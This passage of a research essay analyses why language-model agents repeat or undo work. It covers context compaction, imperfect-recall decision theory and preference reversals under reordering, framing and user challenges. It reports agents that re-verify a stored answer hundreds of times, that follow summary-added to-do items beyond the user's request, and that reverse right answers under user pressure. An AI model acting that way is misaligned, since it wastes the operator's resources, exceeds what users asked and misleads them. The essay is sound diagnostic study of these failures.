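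Finally, Min and colleagues restored the apps to their state at each of 590 compactions and let the agent continue for up to five actions, using the context from either before or after the compaction. At the first action, compaction added about 11 errors and 3 repeated calls per 100 actions. The effect on repeated calls grew at the second action and stayed positive after that. This pattern fits an agent that tries to carry on, runs into an error and then looks up what it needs, so some of the repeats may have been useful. The count also includes repeated calls that returned something new.

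These experiments don't fully separate an agent losing its place from an agent losing facts, because "the twelfth song is in the playlist" is also a fact that a good summary could include. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be missing information, a distorted account of progress, or the agent's failure to use what the summary contains.

The comparison with truncation also varies by model. The table shows what share of 168 other AppWorld tasks agents solved. The first two rows come from Min and colleagues, who used a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the third comes from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026).

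| Model | Full history | Summaries | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 63.7% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 82.7% | 46.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1% | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Only Kimi did better with truncation, so the idea that agents lose their place rests mainly on the three experiments that compared contexts at the same point in a run.

### Checking an answer that is still in memory

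Some agents repeat work even when compaction has preserved the result. *Same Context, Different Agents* tested a form of compaction that rewrites a short working memory after every step. The memory holds the goal, the finished work, computed values with their evidence, and anything still open. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to find which of four stock exchanges had the mining firms with the highest average market value. It normally answered in five to seven calls. With compaction, it had recorded the same answer by its ninth call, but then took about 300 more actions to verify it.

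On one benchmark of business questions, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more model calls with compaction, and none did without it. Part of the increase comes from rewriting the memory, which takes an extra call at every step, but doubling a run of seven calls gives only 14.

The same compaction method led to different kinds of repetition in different models. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 81% of repeated actions rechecked a value that was still in memory. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, 14% did, and the study attributes their repeats mainly to fetching information that a rewrite had dropped. Loops were also more common on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks with one to three steps and in 70% on tasks with eleven or more.

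An agent that keeps rechecking a value may still have lost part of its record, because the memory may keep the value but drop the fact that the agent has already verified it four times. If the memory still lists verification as an open item, the agent has a reason to check again at every step. An experimenter could test this by adding a line to the memory after each successful check. If the agent kept checking, a lost record could not be the explanation.

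GPT-5.5's 300 actions also resemble self-pumping, because the agent kept using up resources after it had its answer. But if it didn't know about its earlier checks, each new one may have seemed worthwhile. The behaviour would be better evidence of conflicting preferences if the agent knew how often it had checked, judged that further checks weren't worthwhile, and made them anyway.

### Instructions that a summary adds

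Compaction can also put new tasks into the agent's context. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found requests for decisions or next steps in 21 of them. They also examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for AppWorld agents. Almost all the identifiers in these summaries came from the apps' outputs or an earlier summary, but 67.7% of the to-do items came from neither.

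That figure is not an error rate, because the model has to work out its plan for the next step, and that plan often won't appear in an app's output. But some of these items changed the task. In one case, the user wanted the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed sending the movie list as a next step, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

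Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in a summary. The agent's earlier observations did not support 22 of these entries and contradicted another three.

Most of these failures were wrong actions, not repeated ones. Compaction can also reopen a settled subgoal, as in the earlier example where it turned an instruction to change one file into an instruction to change both. An observer might mistake this change in the agent's instructions for a change of mind.

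The analysis covers only failed runs, and agents probably follow summary entries in successful runs too. An experiment by Min and Chen gives stronger evidence of harm. When they removed unsupported entries, the agents solved tasks more consistently.

### Compaction in longer contexts

Most of these experiments compact the history after a few thousand tokens, while real coding agents can often run for hundreds of thousands. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested frontier models with compaction limits of 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs. The limit made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing papers at the lowest limit, scoring 0.38, against about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens and above.

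Salle and colleagues argue that compaction often does little harm on these benchmarks because the agent's progress stays on disk and the agent can reread its files. Rules that existed only in the context were easier to lose. On the program-building tasks, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth.

The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark and measured scores without counting loops. An agent that rereads the same files after every compaction could get the same score with more steps, so these results don't show that frontier agents avoid repeating themselves after compaction.

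Files also preserve the agent's work better than its reasons. If a summary left out the date-parser agent's objection to design A, the files would show that design B was in place but not why. The agent could then switch back to A without any change in its preferences.

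## Can repetition be rational for an agent that forgets?

An agent that has lost the record of a call may be right to repeat it, given what it now knows. It is harder to say whether a run full of such repeats can be reasonable. Game theorists have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s, under the name *imperfect recall*.

A decision maker has imperfect recall if, at some decision, it has forgotten something it knew or did earlier. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that perfect recall combines three independent properties: players never forget what they did, never forget what they knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart. Compaction can break all three, because a summary may leave out a search the agent ran, leave out what the search found, or make it unclear whether a step is finished or still to come.

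### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. At an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one, and he knows this before he sets out.

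He can't plan to take the second exit, because his plan has to treat both exits alike. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But he can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$. The plan is therefore worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

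on average. This is greatest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals $4/3$.

A driver with a perfect memory would have no reason to randomise, because he could continue at the first exit, leave at the second and get 4. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a result from 1957, that randomising can help a forgetful decision maker only if he may face the same situation twice in one run without being able to tell the two occasions apart. They call this *absentmindedness*. Without it, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of each probability, so setting each probability to 0 or 1 does at least as well as randomising. The absentminded driver uses $p$ twice on the same journey, so his payoff is a curve that peaks at a value of $p$ between 0 and 1.

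### Should the driver change his mind at an exit?

Suppose the driver cannot randomise, so he plans always to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that this plan takes him past both exits, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now would be worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2$, while continuing is worth 1. He now wants to exit, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. But if he acts on this reasoning, he will leave at the first exit and get 0.

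The random plan leads to a similar conflict. With $p = 2/3$, the driver reaches the second exit on two-thirds of his journeys, so when he is at an exit, the chance that it is the first is $1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5$. If he could now reset the probability of continuing at this exit and any later one, he would lower it to $1/3$.

In a reply, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency. At an exit, the driver controls only what he does there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he expects to continue there with probability $2/3$, his two options are worth

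$$\text{exit now: } \tfrac35 \cdot 0 + \tfrac25 \cdot 4 = \tfrac85$$

$$\text{continue now: } \tfrac35\left(\tfrac13 \cdot 4 + \tfrac23 \cdot 1\right) + \tfrac25 \cdot 1 = \tfrac85$$

They are worth the same, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

This reply works only if the driver can randomise. In a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai points out that neither choice passes the test if he can't. A driver who always continues would rather exit just this once, while one who always exits would rather continue just this once, since he expects to take the next exit and get home. Dai proposes working out the best plan from the starting point and carrying it out at every exit.

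Piccione and Rubinstein wrote in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), that they were still confused about how to resolve the example. They questioned why the driver's choice at one exit should give him no evidence about what he will do at an identical one.

The dispute has continued. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that a driver at an exit should continue with probability 0.53. They say that seeing an exit is news, because it rules out the possibility that he has already left the highway. Their figure maximises

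$$\frac{2(4p - 3p^2)}{1+p}$$

A commenter on Dai's post had derived the same formula and rejected it as a guide to action, because it counts a journey past both exits twice although the driver is paid only once. Milano and Perea argue against rival views that a driver who doesn't update his beliefs as they propose will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose him money. That is a good reason to hold those beliefs, but it doesn't show that he should act on them when driving. Continuing with probability 0.53 earns him about 1.28 per journey, compared with 1.33 under the original plan.

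The view from the bar is the relevant one for an agent's designer, who cares how the agent does on average over many runs. A model at temperature zero makes the same choice at both exits if its context is the same at both, so it can't decide to exit at only one of them. Piccione and Rubinstein leave the paradox open, but they too say the agent should commit to the plan that was best at the outset.

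### Trying a broken tool again

Suppose an agent has two search tools, only one of which works, and doesn't know which. After each failed try, the harness erases the record of it. If the agent always picks the same tool, there is a 50% chance that it picks the broken one and never succeeds. If it picks at random each time, it has a 50% chance of success on every try and needs two tries on average. An agent with memory would switch tools after one failure, so it would need one or two tries, or 1.5 on average.

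The random agent tries the broken tool at least twice in a quarter of its runs. If the tool returns the same error each time, a loop detector will flag those runs, even though the agent has kept the same goal, a search that works, and is following the best plan available to it.

Memory helps more when there are more options. With ten tools, one of which works, the random agent needs ten tries on average and the agent with a memory needs 5.5. In nine cases out of ten, an agent that always picks the same tool never succeeds.

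Computer scientists call such problems *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs, in which the agent sees only part of its environment's state. A *memoryless policy* chooses each action from the current observation alone. In the two-tool problem the observation never changes, so a memoryless policy can only give each tool a fixed probability. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) that an agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise in a POMDP, but an agent with imperfect recall may need to.

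Randomness is a poor substitute for memory on tasks with several stages. *Armstrong's Axioms and Navigation Strategies* (Deuser and Naumov, 2017) studies machines that navigate with incomplete information, such as robotic vacuum cleaners. If a robot with memory can get from the hall to the kitchen, and from the kitchen to its charger, it can get from the hall to the charger. The paper shows that this inference can fail for a robot without memory, because the two routes may pass through places that look the same but require different turns, and the robot can't tell which route it is on.

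Sometimes randomness makes things worse. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player makes a move, forgets it, and must then make a second move that fits the first. An agent could face this problem if it writes dates to a file in one of two formats, loses the record of which it used, and then has to write the code that reads the file. The two pieces of code will match if it always chooses the same format, but will often clash if it chooses at random. A fixed habit can also preserve a bad choice, because changing only one piece would break the program.

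An agent's best plan therefore depends on the task, and finding it can be very hard. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tried a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer, but it failed on all but tiny problems. A language model probably wouldn't find the best mixture of actions without help.

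### Checking a finished step again

Checking is a more realistic case, because agents often have good reason to doubt their own work. In an invented example, an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it forgot to back up a database. If the backup is still missing later, the agent will lose 50 steps. A check takes 2 steps and is always accurate, and we ignore the steps needed to make a missing backup.

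Without a check, the agent loses an average of $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ steps, so a 2-step check is sensible. Checking saves steps on average whenever the chance of a missing backup is above 4%.

After the check, the backup certainly exists. But if the harness then wipes the record of the check, the context looks just as it did before, so the agent again sees a 10% chance that the backup is missing and decides to check. Only the first check is useful. Three checks take 6 steps, more than the agent would have lost on average by never checking, and 25 checks take 50 steps, as many as the loss it was trying to avoid.

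The agent's mistake is to keep using the figure of 10%. If it knew that it always checks and then forgets, it would realise that it has probably checked already. That would be a reason to move on, but if it always moved on, it would never have checked, and the chance would be 10% after all. The driver's reasoning goes round in the same way, and again randomising helps. If the agent moves on with probability $s$ and otherwise checks, it makes $(1-s)/s$ checks on average and moves on without any check with probability $s$. Its average cost is

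$$C(s) = \frac{2(1-s)}{s} + 5s$$

which is lowest when $s = \sqrt{2/5}$, or about 0.63.

| What the agent does | Average cost in steps |
|---|---|
| Never checks | 5 |
| Checks after every wipe | 2 per check, without end |
| Checks 37% of the time and otherwise moves on | 4.3 |
| Checks once and leaves itself a reliable note | 2, plus the cost of the note |

At the best rate of checking, 63% of the agent's decisions come before any check, so its doubt should be 6.3%, not 10%. Moving on then loses it 3.2 steps on average. Checking takes 2 steps, plus an average of 1.2 for unnecessary checks later, so the two options are equally good. Aumann, Hart and Perry found the same balance for the driver.

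An agent that followed this plan would make three or more checks in only about 5% of its runs. Forgetting can therefore justify an occasional unnecessary check, but not a long series of them. Even if GPT-5.5 took its 300 or so extra actions because it had forgotten its earlier checks, it was treating each check as if it were the first, which is not a good plan for a forgetful agent.

Endless checking is a dominated course of action, since the agent could have done better by never checking. The agent wrongly estimates what it has already done. Its checking doesn't reveal conflicting preferences, because it only wants to lose as few steps as possible.

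Piccione and Rubinstein show that a mistaken belief of this kind can expose someone to a sort of money pump. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a forgetful person will face one decision or two identical ones. At each decision he believes the two cases are equally likely, so he accepts a bet that wins him $1.10 in the one-decision case and loses him $1 in the other. But in the two-decision case he takes the bet twice and loses $2, so he loses 45 cents on average. His preferences are consistent, but he overlooks that he gets the offer more often when it is bad for him.

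A reliable note would end the repeated checks. Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately exclude such aids from their model, but most language-model agents can write to a file. In the backup example, the note only has to be reliable enough for the agent to put the chance of a missing backup below 4%.

### How well does the theory fit language-model agents?

Almost no published work seems to use imperfect recall to explain loops in language-model agents. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) rejects the view that AI agents never need to forget, but its examples concern other situations, such as a test in simulation where an agent must not know whether it has been in the simulation before. The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues mentions a driving assistant that has to judge how good a human driver is but may not store information about that person.

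*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested language models in games with hidden information under different memory conditions, and measured how often their actions stayed the same regardless of the state of the game. Memory made this less common in 9 of 13 comparisons and slightly more common in one. These models may therefore have relied more on fixed choices when they could remember less, like a forgetful agent that always picks the same tool. But these games are very different from long coding tasks.

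The theory also applies to only some of the loops in earlier sections. An agent with its full history in context is not absent-minded, so its loops need another explanation. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) suggests that memory is only part of the problem. In ScienceWorld, adding a memory to an agent helped modestly, while a component that controlled how the agent carried out its actions helped more.

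The absent-minded driver fits an agent better after compaction, but still loosely. The driver forgets completely, whereas a summary gives the agent partial recall. The summary may preserve a decision without the reasons for it, which is sometimes enough. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of an army officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them whether to fire. The agent's context will also rarely be identical twice, since the summary's wording and the latest messages will differ. The agent is absent-minded in practice only if it can't tell from those differences that it has been there before.

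Sampling gives a forgetful agent some of the randomness it needs, but not necessarily the right amount. Suppose a model at temperature 1 chooses one of the two search tools 90% of the time, although each is equally likely to be the one that works. It needs 5.6 tries on average, compared with 2 if it chose evenly. At temperature 2 it needs 2.7, and at temperature 0.5 about 41.5. At temperature zero, half of its runs never succeed. The operator usually sets the temperature, and it affects every token the model writes, so raising it to get the agent to switch from a broken tool could also garble its tool calls.

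The biggest difference is that the driver knows he is forgetful. An agent whose summary reads like a complete record has no reason to suspect that it has already made a check. Its awareness can also change during a run, since it can see its whole history before the first compaction but may not know what is missing afterwards. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board studies drivers whose uncertainty varies in a similar way. He finds that the best plan made in advance may no longer look best when the driver has to act, and that a driver with more information may do worse than one with less. Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply for the original driver may therefore not hold for such an agent.

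An experimenter could test whether an agent's repeated checks are a reasonable response to forgetting by changing how many steps each check takes. In the backup example, if a check takes 6 steps instead of 2, an agent that weighs steps used against steps saved should stop checking, because it expects to save at most 5. If the agent keeps checking even though its context clearly states the new number, it is more likely to be copying an old call or following a habit from training.

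## Do a model's choices reverse with order, wording and context?

An agent can waste steps by copying an old call or forgetting an earlier check, even if its preferences don't conflict. Preferences are a more likely cause of the wasted steps if the model ranks the same options differently depending on how the context presents them. Such a model could drop design A because of an irrelevant change in its context, even with a complete record of its work.

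Researchers mostly look for such reversals with questionnaires, not agents. They ask a model to choose between options, then present the options differently and ask again. A *position effect* occurs when the model's choice changes because the options were reordered but not reworded. A *framing effect* occurs when its choice changes because the same options were described in different words, for example by counting lives saved instead of lives lost.

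### The order of the options

The order of the answers can have very little effect when one answer is clearly right. *Maya a1* (2026) gave the open model gemma4-31b three sets of easy classification questions and rotated the list of answers. Depending on the set, rotation changed the model's answer on 0% to 2.4% of the questions.

Questions of judgement can produce larger effects. *PerSo* (2026) had 15 models choose between two persuaders, listed in random order. Twelve models chose the first 45–58% of the time, but Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models chose the second 60–65.5% of the time. If each choice depended entirely on either content or position, a 65.5% share would mean that position decided at least 31% of the choices.

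An option's position affects a model's choice most when the options are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that covers models used as judges. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models increasingly favoured early options as the list grew, even when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so a preference for low numbers can't explain the effect.

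*CCD-Bench* (2025) found negligible position effects when 17 models chose among ten options. But it pooled the models' results, so a bias towards early options in one model could have cancelled a bias towards late options in another. In a song-choice experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people showed stronger position effects than most models did.

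A position effect may only show that a model has no strong preference. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it chose whichever came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in either order, and at $1,000 it chose the car. They conclude that models use "always pick A" to express indifference. The example fits incomplete preferences equally well. If GPT-4o were indifferent, an extra $10 should be enough to make it choose the money in either order, but the example changed the sum by thousands of dollars.

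### Gains, losses and other wording

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked seven models for advice on high-stakes decisions, describing the same probabilities as gains or as losses. The advice, which could be "yes", "no" or "uncertain", changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Most changes were from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

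Some models are much more sensitive to wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could read up to four cards of further information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. They tended to choose the safe option more often when the outcomes were described as lives saved rather than lives lost. In two of the models, the gap between the two wordings was 28 to 66 percentage points even with the cards. The study cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

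Mazeika and colleagues tested less loaded changes on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, such as typing errors, translations and different labels for the options. The scores they inferred for each outcome stayed highly correlated. However, outcomes with similar scores can still swap ranks when the correlation over a long list is high, and an agent would be most likely to reverse its choices between those outcomes.

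### How to tell noise from a cycle

Neither a single reversal nor a single cycle shows that a model has cyclic preferences. Choosing between each pair of three options by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

A model with a consistent ranking can also produce cycles by chance. Suppose it ranks three options consistently, but chooses the higher-ranked one of each pair only with probability $p$. The chance of a cycle is then

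$$p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2p = p(1-p)$$

which is 21% when $p = 0.7$ and 9% when $p = 0.9$. The table compares this with a model whose preferences really are cyclic.

| How the model answers | Chance that one set of three answers forms a cycle | What many repeats show |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | 25% | No clear majorities |
| Follows a consistent ranking 70% of the time | 21% | Majorities that form a ranking |
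| Follows a cycle 70% of the time | 37% | Majorities that form a cycle |

Researchers who ask each question once in a small experiment could easily miss the difference between 21% and 37%. If they ask each question 100 times, the majority answers will almost certainly show which pattern the model follows. Repetition helps little at temperature zero, where a slight preference produces the same answers as a strong one.

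Even a stable cycle of majorities could come from a model that switches between consistent rankings. Suppose it answers each question using one of three rankings, chosen at random: A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B. A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. No single ranking can satisfy all three of these preferences, so any mixture of rankings must obey

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2$$

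If all three majorities are larger than two-thirds, a mixture of rankings cannot explain them.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether models' choices follow a single ranking with random noise. If they do, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate over C should be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. Every model tested broke this rule on every dataset, by more than sampling noise could explain. But a model can break the rule and still have a clear ranking with no cycle, for example if it chooses A over B and B over C 80% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time.

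### Do models rank options consistently?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short descriptions, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which was worse. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need to repeat the questions. They turned reasoning off because this method reads the first token of the answer. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and each model judged every pair using six sets of descriptions in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

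In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers formed a ranking without cycles. If each choice had been a coin toss, only $7!/2^{21}$ of the sets, or 0.24%, would be expected to do so. The choices were therefore much more consistent than chance, but the preferences were often weak. Only 8 of the 60 sets formed such a ranking when every choice had to have a probability of at least 0.9, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

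Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes were small, such as two adjacent items swapping places, but others were large. In one set, Grok 4.1 ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have consistent and very similar rankings, but these averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. An agent reads its options in one order at a time, so an average ranking may predict its choices poorly.

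Earlier tests had found fewer cycles. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) had ten Llama models choose between gambles and found only a few failures of transitivity, all in versions tuned for chat or instructions. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to compare 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and repeated each question several times in both orders. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1%.

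That is far below the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss. But three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will rarely be close in value, so the test includes few hard choices. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, so their result doesn't show that the models ranked the outcomes consistently within each order.

### Does an improved option keep winning?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested Mazeika and colleagues' claim with harder comparisons. If a model prefers outcome A to a rival B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 rivals, 20 times each.

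An outcome's win rate against a given rival should never fall as the outcome improves. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences of seven win rates met this condition. The table shows the share that met it for some of the models.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
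| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When comparing two versions of the same outcome directly, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time. A model can therefore choose the improved A over the original A, the original A over B, and B over the improved A, which is a cycle.

However, many failed sequences do not contain a cycle. A sequence fails if the win rate drops from 95% to 90%, even though the model still clearly prefers the improved version to the rival. A sequence can also pass without showing a sensible preference, because the win rate never falls if the model rejects all seven versions every time. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, 80.1% of sequences passed but only 58.0% showed a statistically significant upward trend.

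Failures were most common for topics such as religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone would have affected all topics equally. But noise affects close choices most, and these topics may contain more close choices.

### Spending a budget consistently

Economists often test preferences by looking at how people spend a budget. If you choose one bundle of goods when you could have afforded another, you reveal that you like the first at least as much. You violate the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) if you then choose the second bundle when the first would have cost less. The same applies if a chain of choices connects the two bundles.

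Suppose an agent twice has 12 steps to divide between tests and searches. The first time, a test takes 1 step and a search takes 2, and the agent chooses 2 tests and 5 searches. The second time, a test takes 2 steps and a search takes 1, and it chooses 5 tests and 2 searches. Each time, the combination it chose on the other occasion would have taken only 9 steps. Its first choice reveals a preference for the first combination and its second reveals the opposite, so it violates the axiom.

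The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious a violation is. It is the largest share of the budget we can count as available without the agent's choices contradicting each other, so an index of 1 means no violation. The agent's index is 0.75, because the rejected bundles cost three-quarters of its budget.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using such tests to evaluate and train language models. The tests don't require people to supply correct answers. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function could explain it. Andrews runs no experiments but reviews several. In one, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) found that GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997 in four kinds of task. Those tasks involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so Andrews suggests that richer tests might find more violations.

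Context can also affect this kind of consistency. Andrews reports that in a 2025 study by Wen, models satisfied GARP substantially less often when the prompt gave them a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), by Tak and colleagues, tested models against a different set of rules, the axioms of expected utility. According to Andrews, violations were widespread, but models complied far better when they reasoned for longer. He considers the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding contested because of Ajayi and colleagues' results.

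### Reversal after "Are you sure?"

A model can reverse its answer when challenged, even if the challenge adds no new information. In 2023, Laban and colleagues asked ten models "Are you sure?" after they answered. The models changed 46% of their answers on average across seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

Recent models seem much less likely to change their answers when a user only expresses doubt. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven frontier models on 240 short moral cases. For each case, they replayed the model's own answer, added one line from the user, and asked for a final answer. They also ran a control that omitted only the user's line, to measure how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

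Asking "Are you sure?" raised the rate of reversals by less than 3 percentage points on average. Telling the model that its answer was wrong raised it by about 8 points, and stating the opposite opinion raised it by 12 or 13. GPT-6 Astra reversed its first answer in 2 of 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?". These figures aren't directly comparable with the 46% from 2023, because the tasks differ and Laban and colleagues had no such control.

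Reversals were much more common when the model was already undecided. Huang and Zhang first asked each question 21 times to see whether the model's answers varied. The line "I don't think your answer is right" had an effect 36.5 points larger when those answers were divided than when all 21 agreed. An agent choosing between two similar designs may therefore be far easier to sway than an average over many questions suggests.

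A reversal can also be a correction. When challenged on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated, and the same challenge made it reverse wrong answers 65.2 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any calculation, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the balance between giving in and self-correction depends on how much the model may write before it answers.

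### From a questionnaire to undone work

The effects that reverse a model's choices in a questionnaire can make an agent undo work only if the order, wording or other relevant context changes during a run, the agent reopens the choice, and it can still switch. Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, could reorder the designs the agent is choosing between, or change the framing by replacing "97 tests pass" with "3 tests fail".

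Even when a change in order could reverse a choice, the agent may never reopen it. Suppose 30% of an agent's design choices depend on order, the order changes in 20% of its runs, and the agent reopens the choice in half of those. It would then reverse the choice in at most 3% of its runs. The work required to switch could lower the figure further.

Models are also less likely to reverse an answer that is still in their context. When Huang and Zhang asked three models their hardest arithmetic problems again, without challenging the first answer, the models changed at most 1.1% of their answers. If the models had answered from scratch each time, 27–41% of the answers would have differed. An agent could therefore become more likely to reverse a decision if its summary leaves that decision out.

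Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing preferences in an agent's setting. They placed their questions inside prompts from SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, and found that the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. But the questions were unrelated to the code, and the models were not choosing between designs they had built themselves.

None of these studies also measured how often the same model undoes its own work as an agent, so their reversal rates don't show how often order or framing causes an agent to undo work. To test the effect of order, an experimenter could first use the same-state test to measure how much a model's design choices depend on it. The model would then work as an agent on tasks involving those choices, and in half of the runs the harness would change the order of the designs at compaction. If order effects cause undone work, the agent should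 abandon finished designs more often in the reordered runs, especially where its choices depended on order in the same-state test.

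## Does deciding afresh at every step cause reversals?

An agent can reverse a choice even when the order and wording of its options stay the same. A language model decides again at every step what to do next. If its judgement varies a little each time, it will sometimes reverse a close decision.

### A model of noisy judgement

The following model is an illustration and doesn't describe any real agent. An agent has two finished designs, A and B. At each step it compares them and uses whichever looks better. Design A really is better, but every comparison contains a random error, and A's advantage is only half the standard deviation of that error. Measured in standard deviations, the agent's estimate of A's advantage at step $t$ is

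$$D_t = 0.5 + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,1)$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_t$ follow a normal distribution and are independent from one step to the next. The agent uses B whenever its estimate is below zero. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, this happens with probability $\Phi(-0.5) = 0.31$. The agent switches when two successive choices differ, so its chance of switching at any step is $2 \times 0.31 \times 0.69 = 0.43$. Over 100 steps it switches about 43 times.

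Suppose the agent instead switches only when the other design looks better by at least one standard deviation. It then leaves A with probability $\Phi(-1.5) = 0.067$ and leaves B with probability $\Phi(-0.5) = 0.31$. Over a long run it must leave A as often as it leaves B, so the share of time $s$ that it spends on A satisfies

$$0.067\,s = 0.31\,(1-s)$$

which gives $s = 0.82$. Its chance of switching at any step is now $2 \times 0.82 \times 0.067 = 0.11$, or about 11 switches in 100 steps.

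| Lead the other design needs | Switches per 100 steps | Time on A | Average wait before leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 69% | 1.4 steps |
| 1 standard deviation | 11 | 82% | 3.2 steps |
| 2 standard deviations | 1 | 91% | 15 steps |

The threshold makes the agent's choices better as well as steadier, because it takes an error of 1.5 standard deviations to leave A but only 0.5 to leave B. But an agent with a high threshold takes a long time to leave B if it starts there.

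If the agent compared the designs only every ten steps, with no threshold, it would switch about four times in 100 steps but still spend 31% of its time on B.

All these figures assume independent errors. If the error were the same at every step, the agent would never switch, though in 31% of runs it would use B throughout. If successive errors were correlated at 0.9, the agent without a threshold would switch about 13 times in 100 steps. Real agents probably make correlated errors, since the context usually contains the earlier choice and the reasons for it. Huang and Zhang's models, for instance, rarely changed an answer that was still in their context.

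The agent in this model has the same goal at every step and errs only in judging which design serves that goal better. If switching uses up steps, the agent follows a dominated course of action because of these errors, not because its preferences conflict.

### How often should an agent replan?

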